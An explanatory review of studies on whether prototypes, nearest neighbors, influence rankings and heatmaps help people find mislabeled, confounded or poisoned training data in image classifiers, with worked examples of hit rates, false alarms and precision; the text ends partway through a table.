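# How well people spot bad training data from prototypes and nearest neighbors

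## Example-based explanations and how an audit is scored

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns to do this from training data, which consists of photographs that people have already labeled, and errors in that data can carry over into the classifier. An exemplar explanation shows some of the training photographs, or parts of them, next to the new photograph to explain the classifier's output. Feature attribution, the more common alternative, scores the new photograph's pixels by their importance to the prediction. Researchers have proposed both methods to help auditors. An auditor is anyone who inspects a model or its data for faults, whether a layperson, an engineer or a specialist such as a radiologist.

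Suppose a classifier of bird species labels a new photograph "red-bellied woodpecker". An auditor wants to know whether the label is right and whether the training photographs that influenced it were sound. What the auditor can find out depends a good deal on which explanation the software shows and how it computed that explanation.

### Four displays of one prediction

The simplest display puts three training photographs of woodpeckers beside the new one. These are its nearest neighbors. A neural network turns a photograph into successive lists of numbers, layer by layer, and the list at a late layer serves as the photograph's representation. Writing $f(x)$ for the representation of the new photograph and $f(x_i)$ for that of training photograph $i$, the distance between them is

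$$d(x, x_i) = \lVert f(x) - f(x_i) \rVert_2 ,$$

the square root of the summed squared differences. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, computed this distance at the last convolutional layer of ResNet-34, a standard image network, because a pilot study had found that layer the most useful of the four they tried. They drew the three neighbors only from the class that the network had predicted. Under that rule an auditor always sees three images labeled "red-bellied woodpecker", even when the bird is something else, and has to judge by eye whether it matches. A search of the whole training set could turn up neighbors with conflicting labels, which is evidence of another sort. In either case the neighbors come after the fact, since ResNet-34 does not consult them when it classifies.

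A part-prototype network, by contrast, classifies a new photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced this design as ProtoPNet. In its woodpecker example, the auditor sees small patches from training photographs, one of a woodpecker's head and one of a wing, each paired with the region of the new photograph that resembles it most. The head has a similarity score of 6.499 and the wing 4.392.

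To get these scores, the network divides its representation of the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each a vector $z$ that corresponds to a region of the image. It also stores learned vectors called part-prototypes, ten for each species. For prototype $p_j$ it measures the squared distance to every cell, turns each distance into a similarity and keeps the largest:

$$g_j(x) = \max_{z} \, \log \frac{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + \epsilon} .$$

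The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the fraction finite when a cell and a prototype coincide. At a large distance the fraction is close to 1 and its logarithm close to 0; as the distance shrinks, the similarity climbs. Only the best-matching cell counts, so a head scores wherever in the picture it happens to be. The score of class $k$ is then a weighted sum,

$$s_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\, g_j(x) ,$$

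which a final step converts into a probability. Training starts with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and any other class, and a later stage pushes the negative weights toward zero. With weights of 1, the head and the wing would together add 10.891 to the woodpecker's score.

A learned vector has no picture to show an auditor, so the training procedure includes a projection. It replaces each prototype of class $k$ with the closest cell from any training photograph of that class:

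$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in Z_k} \lVert z - p_j \rVert_2 ,$$

where $Z_k$ holds all the cells of all the photographs labeled $k$. After projection a prototype is a piece of a real training image. The rule goes by the recorded label, which means that a mislabeled photograph can supply a prototype, and so can a patch of sky. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of these models, lists three grounds for calling them interpretable: the last layer is linear, the decision rests only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the architecture. The third is something an auditor has to check, patch by patch.

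An influence ranking would bring up yet another set of photographs, possibly including some that look nothing like a woodpecker. It orders training examples by their estimated effect on the model's loss, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from a given label. The most direct way to measure the effect of one example is to remove it, train the model again and see what changes. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, write this as

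$$\tau(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) = L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_{-i}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta) ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the trained model and $\theta_{-i}$ for those of a model that never saw example $i$. (Here $z$ means an image together with its label.) With 5,000 training images, this would take 5,000 further rounds of training. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoided the retraining by adapting an approximation from statistics:

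$$I(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta)^{\top} \, H_\theta^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z_i, \theta) .$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which the loss on training example $i$ rises fastest, so training on that example moves the parameters the opposite way. The gradient on the left is the same for the new photograph. The matrix between them is the inverse of the Hessian, $H_\theta$, which contains the second derivatives of the average training loss and measures how sharply that loss curves as the parameters change. The inverse enlarges movement in directions where the loss curves gently and shrinks it where the loss curves sharply. If the rescaled movement for example $i$ and the movement for the new photograph point in similar directions, giving example $i$ more weight lowers the loss on the photograph, so $I$ is negative and the example is helpful.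 Removing an example from a set of $n$ changes its weight by $-1/n$, so $\tau \approx -I/n$.

Papers differ in what the sign of an influence score means and in which label they use to compute the loss. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which studies text classifiers, gives an example a positive score if removing it would lower the model's confidence in its prediction. Computing this score doesn't require the correct label, but when the prediction is wrong, the highest-scoring examples are the ones that support the error.

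Training examples that the model fits badly, which often include mislabeled images, have large gradients and therefore more influence, whatever they look like. An auditor who reads an influence ranking as a list of look-alikes will therefore misread it. In a classifier that Koh and Liang trained to separate dogs from fish, some of the training images that most helped it recognize a fish were photographs of dogs. The ranking is also an estimate, and its derivation assumes a strictly convex loss at its minimum, which deep networks do not have. For a small convolutional network that had not finished training, Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes in loss, over the 100 most influential examples. That is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters. Nguyen and colleagues also relay a more basic criticism, that removing a single example from the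 training data of a large modern network may change too little to distinguish from chance, so it would be better to study groups of examples.

Finally, feature attribution lays a heatmap over the woodpecker photograph. In the simplest version, a pixel's score is the size of the gradient of the class score with respect to that pixel, which measures how much the class score would move if the pixel changed slightly. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) compared many such methods, which assign relevance differently but all return a map the size of the input. If the map highlights a corner of the photograph, the auditor learns where to look but sees no training images, and so has to guess how the model came to rely on that corner.

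### Faults in the data and errors in the output

A mislabeled example is a training example whose recorded label is wrong, such as a downy woodpecker labeled as a red-bellied one. Someone who knows birds can in principle confirm the error by looking at that example alone.

Confounded data are harder to identify. A confounder is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has no valid bearing on the task. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), which uses the term "spurious signal", gives the example of a hospital tag in the corner of a radiograph. If the tag correlates with the diagnosis, a model can learn to predict the diagnosis from the tag. Each radiograph may have a genuine tag and a correct diagnosis, because the fault lies in a pattern across many images. Adebayo and colleagues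 point out that deciding that a pattern is a fault takes knowledge of the subject. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler example, in which every training photograph of one seabird, the crested auklet, has a blue square.

Poisoned data are training examples that someone has deliberately altered or inserted to change what the model learns. They need not look odd or have a wrong label. For each of 591 test images, Koh and Liang tried to flip a dog-or-fish classifier's prediction by altering one of its 1,800 training images too slightly to see and leaving the label unchanged. They succeeded on 335. An attacker may also write wrong labels or plant a marker like the blue square, so poisoning overlaps with the other categories and is distinguished by intent.

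A wrong prediction differs from all three because it concerns the model's output on a new input. The ResNet-34 that Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen used is 73.31% accurate on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, so it misclassifies more than a quarter of the images even without tampering. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues distinguished faults in the training data from faults in the model, such as parameters that a programming error has reset, and from faults at the time of use, such as an input unlike anything in training. Clean data protect against only the first kind, and even a well-built model trained on clean data will misjudge hard cases.

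Conversely, faulty data can produce correct predictions. In the same study, the researchers pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network on these images. The network could tell pictures of sky from pictures of bamboo with 97% accuracy, even with no animals in them. An auditor who only checks predictions will find nothing wrong with such a model as long as the animals keep appearing against the same backgrounds.

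### What studies ask auditors to do

Experiments with exemplar explanations measure several different things and call them all usefulness. In some, participants judge a single prediction. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, for example, had them say whether a predicted label was right. In others, participants judge the whole model. In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers and to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a model for sale. In the 2022 study, 200 people answered a similar question about deployment. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals but didn't tell the other, so the members of the second group were blinded auditors.

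Another task is to flag individual training examples for correction. In part-prototype networks, auditors can also act on a unit, meaning a single prototype, neuron or learned feature that a person can inspect separately. Bontempelli and colleagues let a user mark a prototype as confounded and then retrained the network to avoid it. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids retraining. It computes in advance a large set of final layers that perform about equally well. When a user rejects a prototype, the software selects from the layers that give that prototype no weight.

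Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another, partly because the tasks draw on different knowledge. A birdwatcher can reject a wrong species label without any explanation, yet may not know whether a model that relies on backgrounds is fit for sale. In the 2020 study, for example, the heatmaps for such a model did mark the planted sky and bamboo, and for each type of heatmap a majority of participants reported that it missed the part of the image they expected. Yet the median ratings for the model were 2, 2 and 3, and some participants still recommended it. Participants rejected a model trained on mislabeled examples much more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but they relied overwhelmingly on its predictions and made little use of the heatmaps. The 2022 study included a control group that saw predictions without explanations, which can help separate the influence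 of the two.

Acting on a fault is a further step. When Donnelly and colleagues removed prototype 414 from one of their models, the weight on prototype 415, a fairly different patch, roughly doubled. If two patches respond to the same confounder, an auditor who correctly removes one may leave the model's behavior largely unchanged. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) give the general warning in the title of their paper, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. A proxy task is an easier stand-in for the decision that matters.

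### Hits, false alarms and rare faults

When each item is either faulty or sound, two rates describe an auditor's performance. The hit rate is the share of faulty items the auditor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items the auditor flags by mistake. How far to trust a flag is measured by precision, the share of flags that are correct. Precision depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all items that are faulty.

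For example, an auditor might review 1,000 training images, of which 50 are mislabeled, a base rate of 5%. Suppose the auditor has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correctly labeled | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The auditor flags 135 images and is right about 40 of them, a precision of about 30%. Most of the flags are wrong although the auditor is quite good, because there are 19 sound images for every mislabeled one and a small share of a large group outnumbers a large share of a small group. With $h$ for the hit rate, $f$ for the false-alarm rate and $b$ for the base rate,

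$$\text{precision} = \frac{h\,b}{h\,b + f\,(1-b)} .$$

If only 10 of the 1,000 images were mislabeled, the same auditor would raise 8 true flags and 99 false ones, and precision would drop to 7.5%. Plain accuracy is misleading when few images are mislabeled. The auditor in the table judges 89.5% of the images correctly, but someone who flagged nothing would score 95%.

The harm from false alarms depends on what happens to the flagged images. If a second person rechecks them all, the audit is well worth doing, because 135 checks find 40 faults, whereas 135 images picked at random would contain about 7. If the flagged images are deleted without a recheck, the data's owner loses 95 good photographs and still keeps 10 bad ones. If the recheck needs a specialist whose time is expensive, even 135 checks may cost too much.

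The same arithmetic applies to prototypes. Chen and colleagues' bird classifier has ten prototypes for each of 200 species, or 2,000 in all. If 40 of them were confounded, a base rate of 2%, an auditor with the rates above would flag 228 prototypes. Only 32 of those would be confounded, a precision of 14%.

Experiments rarely reproduce such low base rates, because participants would spend most of their time on good items. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen used equal numbers of correctly classified images, misclassified images and adversarial images (ones with small alterations that make the network err), so two thirds of the predictions were wrong. At that base rate, the auditor in the table would have a precision of 94%. For the natural images, they later reweighted the results by how often each kind occurs in the original data. This is the right correction, but it assumes that people would behave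 the same way if errors were rare.

The "false alarm measure" in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues is an automatic score that compares the explanations a sound model and a confounded model yield for images containing the confounder. A high value suggests that the explanation method could make a sound model look defective. No person flags anything, so the score is not a false-alarm rate in the sense used above.

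### Simulated and human auditors

Many results in this field come from audits without human participants. To test whether influence could help clean a dataset, Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10% of the training emails in a spam collection, ordered the emails by influence, and simulated an inspector who worked down the list and restored every flipped label. This inspector has a 100% hit rate on the emails it reaches and a false-alarm rate of zero. The experiment is a fair test of the ordering, but it doesn't show how many flipped labels a person would overlook or how many correct labels a person would change by mistake.

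In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) built a less idealized substitute for human participants by training a machine-learning model on the same information a participant would see. In one task, the simulated auditor had to judge whether a table of personal data contained a planted error. The error replaced the ages of 10% of the adults who earned more than $50,000 with the average age, 38. The explanations were feature attributions, so the study applies to example-based explanations only by analogy. Given 1,000 data points with scores from either of two attribution methods, SHAP and GAM, the simulated auditor was right every time. People recruited online, 20 for each method, saw the same scores in scatter plots and were right 67.4% of the time with SHAP and 64.4% with GAM.

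The displays ranked in the same order for people as for the simulated auditor. With LIME, a third attribution method, the simulated auditor scored 75.9% and people scored 48.0%. With predictions and no explanation, the scores were 67.3% and 40.7%. A simulation can therefore rule out displays that lack the necessary information before anyone pays for a user study. But it cannot supply a human hit rate, and Chen and colleagues caution against reading simulated accuracy as usefulness to a person. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, also says that simulation cannot yet replace participants, partly because of cognitive biases.

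The gap matters most for influence rankings, where researchers have worked far more on speeding up computation than on studying users. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues knew of no earlier work on tracing predictions to training data that had asked users what they need, so they interviewed 10 practitioners and surveyed 31 model developers. The developers generally preferred to see the effect of groups of examples, but the standard formula computes the effect of single ones. The study did not test whether anyone could use such a ranking to find a fault.

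## Finding mislabeled training examples

Researchers can easily create label errors by flipping some of the labels in a dataset. Most experiments on exemplar explanations and wrong labels do this, then test whether a method helps find the flipped labels. Software usually takes the place of the person who would check the flagged items.

### How examples can expose a wrong label

Suppose the training set contains a downy woodpecker labeled "red-bellied woodpecker". An auditor can look up its nearest neighbors in the whole training set. If the network's representation separates the species well, most of the neighbors are correctly labeled downy woodpeckers, and the odd label stands out.

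As a simple rule, the auditor might flag an item when at least three of its five nearest neighbors carry a different label. Imagine a dataset with two classes in which a random 10% of the labels are wrong, and assume that all five neighbors truly belong to the item's own class. Each neighbor then disagrees with a mislabeled item with probability 0.9, and with a correctly labeled one with probability 0.1. The hit rate is

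$$h = \sum_{m=3}^{5} \binom{5}{m}\, 0.9^{m}\, 0.1^{5-m} \approx 0.991 ,$$

and exchanging the two probabilities gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.009. With one label in ten wrong, about 93% of the flags would be correct.

With real data, the network that computes the representations has learned from the same labels that are under suspicion. If it has memorized the downy woodpecker's wrong label, it may place that example among the red-bellied woodpeckers, where the neighbors' labels match the wrong label.

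An influence ranking starts from a mistake in the network's output. Suppose the network classifies a new photograph of a downy woodpecker as "red-bellied". An auditor who knows the right label can compute the loss for that label and rank the training examples by how much they raise it. In Koh and Liang's notation, harmful examples have a positive $I$. The mislabeled woodpecker should rank high because it trained the network to make this error. The method requires some photographs whose labels the auditor already trusts.

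However, a harmful example may be correctly labeled. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) trained a network on the original labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and it mistook a 4 for a 2. Six of the ten most influential training images were harmful, and all six were 2s that resembled the misread digit. An auditor who relabeled those images without looking at them would damage good data.

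Another version needs no misclassified photograph. It measures the influence of each training example on its own loss. From the approximation $\tau \approx -I/n$, removing example $i$ raises its own loss by about

$$\tau(z_i, z_i) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i, \theta)^{\top} H_\theta^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i, \theta) .$$

When the rest of the data contradict an example's label, the network fits that label only because the example is in the training set, so removing the example makes a large difference to the fit. In Koh and Liang's 2017 spam experiment, a simulated inspector checked examples in order of this difference, largest first.

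A mislabeled outlier with a very large gradient can also rank near the top for many unrelated photographs. It explains almost nothing about any one prediction, but its repeated appearance suggests to an auditor that its label may be wrong. Counting how often each training example appears takes little extra work once the software has computed the rankings.

### Ambiguous items and clustered errors

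These methods assume that an auditor can recognize a wrong label on seeing it. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, found it hard to define a wrong label in general. If every input $x$ has a single true class $f(x)$, an example is mislabeled when its recorded label differs from $f(x)$. But a blurred photograph or an unclear radiograph may be compatible with two classes. For such cases they treat the truth as a probability for each class and call an example $(x, y)$ mislabeled when

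$$P(Y = y \mid X = x) < \tau$$

for some chosen threshold $\tau$ (here a probability, unrelated to the change in loss above). They ask what to do with an input that belongs to one class with probability 99% and to another with probability 1%, when the recorded label is the unlikely one. With a threshold of 5% the label counts as an error, although nobody necessarily made a mistake.

Nobody knows these probabilities, so an auditor has to judge from the examples nearby. This works when similar examples are plentiful and nearly all have the same label. When they are plentiful but split evenly between two classes, every example has neighbors with the other label, but George and colleagues would count none of the labels as wrong. Judging is hardest when similar examples are few, because an odd label may be an error or may belong to a rare but genuine case.

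An audit that deletes every flagged item would remove rare cases mistaken for errors along with the real errors. George and colleagues note that these rare cases supply the last few percentage points of accuracy in the best classifiers and can carry most of the information about underrepresented groups.

Clustered errors cause a different problem, because the neighbors are wrong too. Clusters arise easily when a company labels its data with hand-written rules, since one faulty rule can mislabel every item that meets its conditions. George and colleagues describe this kind of labeling as common in fields such as fraud detection, where experts' time is scarce. If 70% of the labels in one region are wrong, the five-neighbor rule's hit rate there falls to 16% and its false-alarm rate rises to 84%. The auditor would mostly flag correct labels, since they are in the minority.

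Random label flips, which most experiments use, are therefore an easier case for nearest neighbors. George and colleagues' benchmark of detection methods, which covers text and tabular data, includes both random errors and errors from imperfect labeling rules.

### Heatmaps under right and wrong labels

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether feature attribution reveals wrong labels. They trained a network to tell birds from dogs on 8,600 images, 10% of which had flipped labels. The flipped labels lowered accuracy on new images to 88%, compared with 94% for a network trained on clean labels.

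The study compared two heatmaps of the same training image, one from a network trained on the image with its correct label and the other from a network with the same settings trained on it with the wrong label. It scored each pair with the structural similarity index, which compares the local patterns of two pictures and equals 1 when they are identical. Scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across all the attribution methods tested. An auditor looking at such a heatmap would have little chance of telling whether the label was right.

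One reason to expect this is that a heatmap method takes a trained network, an input and an output to explain, so the recorded label can affect the heatmap only through training, where it is one label among 8,600. In a network with a single output for two classes, the gradient for "dog" is also the gradient for "bird" with its sign reversed, so a map that shows only magnitudes looks the same for both.

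The similarity score is an indirect measure, since two heatmaps can be similar overall but differ in a spot that matters to a person. It would also help to know how similar the heatmaps are when two networks train on the same correct label. Still, a method is a poor candidate for finding flipped labels if its heatmaps barely change when the label does.

Participants in the same study rated whole models that classified ten breeds of dog, rather than searching for wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues recruited them through a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. In the mislabeling condition, the researchers had randomized every training label, so the model's predictions were bound to be mostly wrong. This helps explain why participants relied on the predictions, because anyone who knew the breeds could see the errors and reject the model.

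Although participants attributed their decisions to the predictions, the type of heatmap affected how far apart they rated the sound model and the model with random labels. On the scale from 1 to 5, participants who saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, gave the sound model an average of 3.77 and the model with random labels 1.31. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, the averages were 2.81 and 1.94.

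Adebayo and colleagues add that participants may have relied on predictions because of the task. They had chosen familiar dog breeds, and people who can't judge the labels themselves might rely more on the heatmaps. Radiographs would be a fairer test of this than dog photographs.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) ran an experiment closer to a realistic labeling mistake. They built two datasets for a detector of buses and trains and trained a network on each. The positive images showed buses or trains in the sound dataset, but in the mislabeled one they all showed cars, vans or trucks, as if someone had collected images from too broad a category. Participants had to say which network was more likely to classify particular images correctly and which one a company should deploy at a station.

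Before answering, participants studied 32 sample images with both networks' predictions. One group saw no heatmaps. The others saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad, from GradCAM (another common attribution method) or from an "oracle", either during the study phase only or during the questions as well. The oracle used simple rules to draw artificial heatmaps from the two networks' outputs. When both kinds of heatmap were on screen, the difference between them always revealed the right answer, so the oracle should show roughly the most that heatmaps could help with this task.

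| Heatmaps shown | During study phase only | During study phase and questions |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| GradCAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

Participants without heatmaps answered 67.8% of the questions correctly. None of the differences from that figure was significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Even the oracle did not clearly improve accuracy. The difference closest to significance was a drop to about chance level in the group that saw SmoothGrad heatmaps throughout.

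Im and colleagues recruited 43 people and excluded one, leaving only five to seven in each group. The published confidence intervals match a calculation that treats each answer as independent. Answers from the same person tend to be correlated, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The study cannot rule out a moderate benefit or moderate harm.

Afterwards, five of the 12 people who saw the oracle wrote that one network mistook cars for buses and trains, compared with one of the six who saw no heatmaps and three of the 24 who saw ordinary ones. That description nearly identifies the labeling error, but all of them had to infer it from the networks' behavior because nobody saw the mislabeled training images.

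### Influence rankings on planted errors

For exemplar methods, researchers have mostly measured how early mislabeled examples appear in a ranking. Chen and colleagues classify Koh and Liang's label checks, and those of a related method, as simulations that follow a hand-written rule. Chen and colleagues' own comparison of simulated and human auditors did not cover wrong labels.

Khanna, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels*, extended the spam experiment to groups of examples. They describe each email by its gradient $f_i$, which records how a small change in the parameters would affect the model's fit to that email. The similarity of two emails is

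$$\kappa(x_i, x_j) = f_i^{\top} F^{-1} f_j ,$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, is an average of products of gradients. The formula has the same shape as the influence function with $F$ in place of the Hessian, so it requires no second derivatives. A greedy procedure then builds up a set $S$ of training emails that makes

$$z_S^{\top} K_{SS}^{-1} z_S$$

as large as possible. Here $z_S$ contains each selected email's average similarity to the emails that the model got wrong, and $K_{SS}$ contains the similarities among the selected emails themselves. Its inverse reduces the credit for choosing near-duplicates. That could help a person faced with clustered errors, because a short list would cover several clusters instead of repeating one, although Khanna and colleagues did not test this.

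They set aside 500 of the 4,137 training emails as a trusted set and flipped the labels of 20% of the rest, or about 727 emails. They then simulated the same kind of inspection as Koh and Liang, checking emails in the order the new method selected them. With the new ranking, the inspector repaired a larger share of the flips and reached a higher test accuracy than with the self-influence ranking or random order. Part of the advantage may come from the trusted emails, because the new ranking uses the model's mistakes on them and the self-influence ranking doesn't.

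In a separate experiment, Khanna and colleagues selected the 300 MNIST training images that seemed most responsible for errors on 4s and 9s, then picked out the 50 most badly formed digits by eye. Removing those 50 and retraining gave about the same accuracy as removing the top 100 in the ranking, which suggests that human selection added something. Removing the top 200 gave higher accuracy, which they take as a sign that the algorithm had caught harmful images they had missed. The evidence for both conclusions is weak because they measured the improvement on the same test set whose errors they had used to choose the images. They were also looking for malformed digits, which may have had correct labels.

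Adebayo and colleagues ran a small test of self-influence alongside their work on heatmaps. For 50 examples, the method required checking an average of 11% of the training set, or about 950 images. If that figure is the average depth at which a flipped example appeared, the ranking was much better than chance. A random order would have given 50%, and a perfect order would have given 5% because a tenth of the data was flipped. No person did the checking here either, and Adebayo and colleagues caution that the method needs much more testing.

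In February 2026, Jørgensen and colleagues studied labeling bias, in which errors fall mainly on one group, rather than random errors. They kept only the 4s and 9s from MNIST and relabeled a random 20% of the 9s as 4s, which gave about 1,190 of the 11,791 images wrong labels. They estimated each training image's influence using only the diagonal of the Hessian, which ignores interactions between parameters but keeps the computation manageable. They then averaged each image's influence over all the test images that the network misclassified, and counted how many training images scored above a threshold.

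At a threshold of 0.5, the researchers detected almost 90% of the flipped labels and wrongly flagged 0.40% of the others. That amounts to roughly 1,070 correct flags and 42 false ones, a precision of about 96%. However, they knew which labels they had flipped when they compared thresholds, and an auditor with an unfamiliar dataset would have to choose a threshold without that knowledge.

The ten most harmful training images for a single misclassified digit all had flipped labels. Chance cannot plausibly explain this, because flipped 9s made up about 17% of the images labeled "4", and ten independent random picks from that class would all be flipped about once in 50 million tries.

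The results were much weaker for CheXpert, a collection of chest radiographs. The network, a ResNet18 with 11 million parameters, had to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The researchers changed 20% of the positive labels to negative and computed the Hessian for the last layer only. Scans with flipped labels again tended to have higher influence scores, but so did many other scans. Of the ten most harmful training scans for one misclassified test image, three had flipped labels.

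Jørgensen and colleagues call this "still significant", on the ground that only 20% of the training samples had flipped labels. If each of ten scans had a 20% chance of being a flipped one, the probability of finding three or more would be

$$P(X \ge 3) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.2^{k}\, 0.8^{10-k} \approx 0.32 .$$

Three of ten is more than the two expected by chance, but the difference is not statistically significant. Chance alone would produce a result at least this good about one time in three.

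The calculation depends on the base rate, and 20% is probably too high. The researchers flipped 20% of the positive labels and describe the two classes as fairly balanced, so about 10% of all the scans had flipped labels. At that rate, the probability falls to 7%. But if the test image was an effusion that the network had missed, most of the harmful scans would be labeled negative. About one in six scans labeled negative had a flipped label, so the probability would be about 22%. None of these figures is strong evidence, and they all assume that the ten scans were drawn independently, which isn't true of scans taken from the top of a ranking.

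The average scores over all the misclassified scans are better evidence that the ranking contains some information about wrong labels. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the last-layer approximation weakened the ranking and that the network may not have learned the radiographs well. The seven unflipped scans in the top ten are also worth checking, because an unflipped label in a medical dataset may still be wrong and some of the harmful scans had odd patterns or artifacts. A radiologist could have sorted the ten scans into label errors, hard cases and correct labels, but the study had no human checkers.

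### Ranking items and showing examples

Simulations that assume a perfect inspector measure only how much sooner ranking brings wrong labels up for review. Showing examples is supposed to improve the inspector's judgment of each item, which could raise the hit rate or lower the false-alarm rate.

A hypothetical audit shows how the two effects combine. An auditor reviews 1,000 items with two possible labels and changes every label that looks wrong. Without examples, the hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. Suppose showing neighbors improves these rates to 90% and 5%.

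| Wrong labels among the 1,000 items | Without examples: corrected / spoiled | With examples: corrected / spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (random order) | 80 / 90 | 90 / 45 |
| 300 (moderately good ranking) | 240 / 70 | 270 / 35 |
| 960 (very good ranking) | 768 / 4 | 864 / 2 |

When the auditor checks labels in random order and without examples, they introduce more errors than they correct. Either a better ranking or a better display would reverse this. With a very good ranking, the list contains so few correctly labeled items that false alarms hardly matter, and examples help mainly by preventing the auditor from missing errors.

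The rates in the last column are assumptions. Showing neighbors could also make judgment worse, since a similar-looking image with a different label may change the label the auditor gives. People did not look for individual wrong labels in any of the experiments described above, so those experiments don't directly compare neighbors with heatmaps for this task. To measure the effects of ranking and of examples, a study would need to show the items in random order to some participants and in ranked order to others, with examples for half of each group. A further group with heatmaps would allow a comparison between heatmaps and neighbors.

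Every positive training image for the mislabeled bus detector was a car labeled "bus or train". Each car's nearest neighbors would mostly be other cars with the same label, so ranking images by disagreement between neighbors would flag few of them. Self-influence would probably do no better, because some 1,500 other examples support each wrong label. But a person who saw a handful of these images with their label could recognize the mistake at once.

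## Finding a confounder from ranked training examples

Finding a confounder requires comparing examples from more than one class. Suppose an influence ranking brings up ten radiographs labeled "pre-puberty" and all ten have a tag. The classifier can use the tag as a shortcut if no other class has tags, but the tag carries no information about age if every radiograph in the collection has one, and the ten images look the same in both cases.

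Chance can also hide a weaker correlation. If 60% of the images in one class and 40% in another have a blue background, a random sample of ten images from the first class will have no more blue backgrounds than a random sample of ten from the second about 24% of the time. With 25 images from each class, this happens about 10% of the time. A ranked list is not a random sample, so it may make the pattern easier or harder to see.

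### Visible and non-visible confounders

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) planted three signals in training images: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. They class the tag and stripes as visible and the blur as non-visible. The blur changes the image, but it adds no object for an auditor to notice and can look like the soft background of an ordinary photo.

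The researchers tried to find suspicious features automatically with a method that cuts images into segments and treats each segment as a candidate feature. The method separated the tag from its surroundings in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

The benchmark *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) has a similar range of planted confounders, including a colored square in a corner, a background scene, and a color cast over the whole image, which represents differences between scanners or sites. A heatmap can outline the square, but no region stands out when the signal covers the entire image. Training images shown side by side might reveal a color cast better, provided that some come from other classes.

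Detection also depends on what the auditor knows beforehand. An informed auditor expects a confounder and can check each retrieved image for one, while a blinded auditor has to think of the possibility first. Real audits often fall between these cases. For example, a radiologist may be wary of hospital tags even if no one has warned them about a particular dataset. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, developers wanted explanations that would adapt to their own intuitions while debugging, but such explanations help only once a developer suspects a problem.

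### Rankings for models with planted confounders

Adebayo and colleagues needed models with known faults to test explanations fairly. They trained networks to sort hand radiographs into five stages of bone age, knee radiographs into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. For each confounded model, they tied one signal to one class, for example by pasting the tag onto every pre-puberty radiograph.

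They then checked that the network really relied on the signal, using what they call a spurious score. For a signal $c$ and its class $j$, this is

$$\text{score} = P\big(\hat{y}(x + c) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big) ,$$

where $x$ is an image without the signal, $x + c$ is the same image with the signal added, and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class. If pasting the tag onto 1,000 radiographs that the network had placed in other classes turns 900 of the predictions into "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9.

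The researchers counted a model as confounded if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. These cutoffs make the comparison clean, but they exclude models that rely only partly on a confounder, which are probably harder to catch.

Three measures compare the explanations that these models yield:

| Measure | What it compares | Meaning of a high value |
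|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The confounded model's explanation of an image with the signal, and an ideal explanation that marks only the signal | The explanation points to the confounder |
| Cause for concern | Both models' explanations of images without the signal | A blinded auditor would see nothing unusual |
| False alarm | Both models' explanations of images with the signal | A sound model could look confounded |

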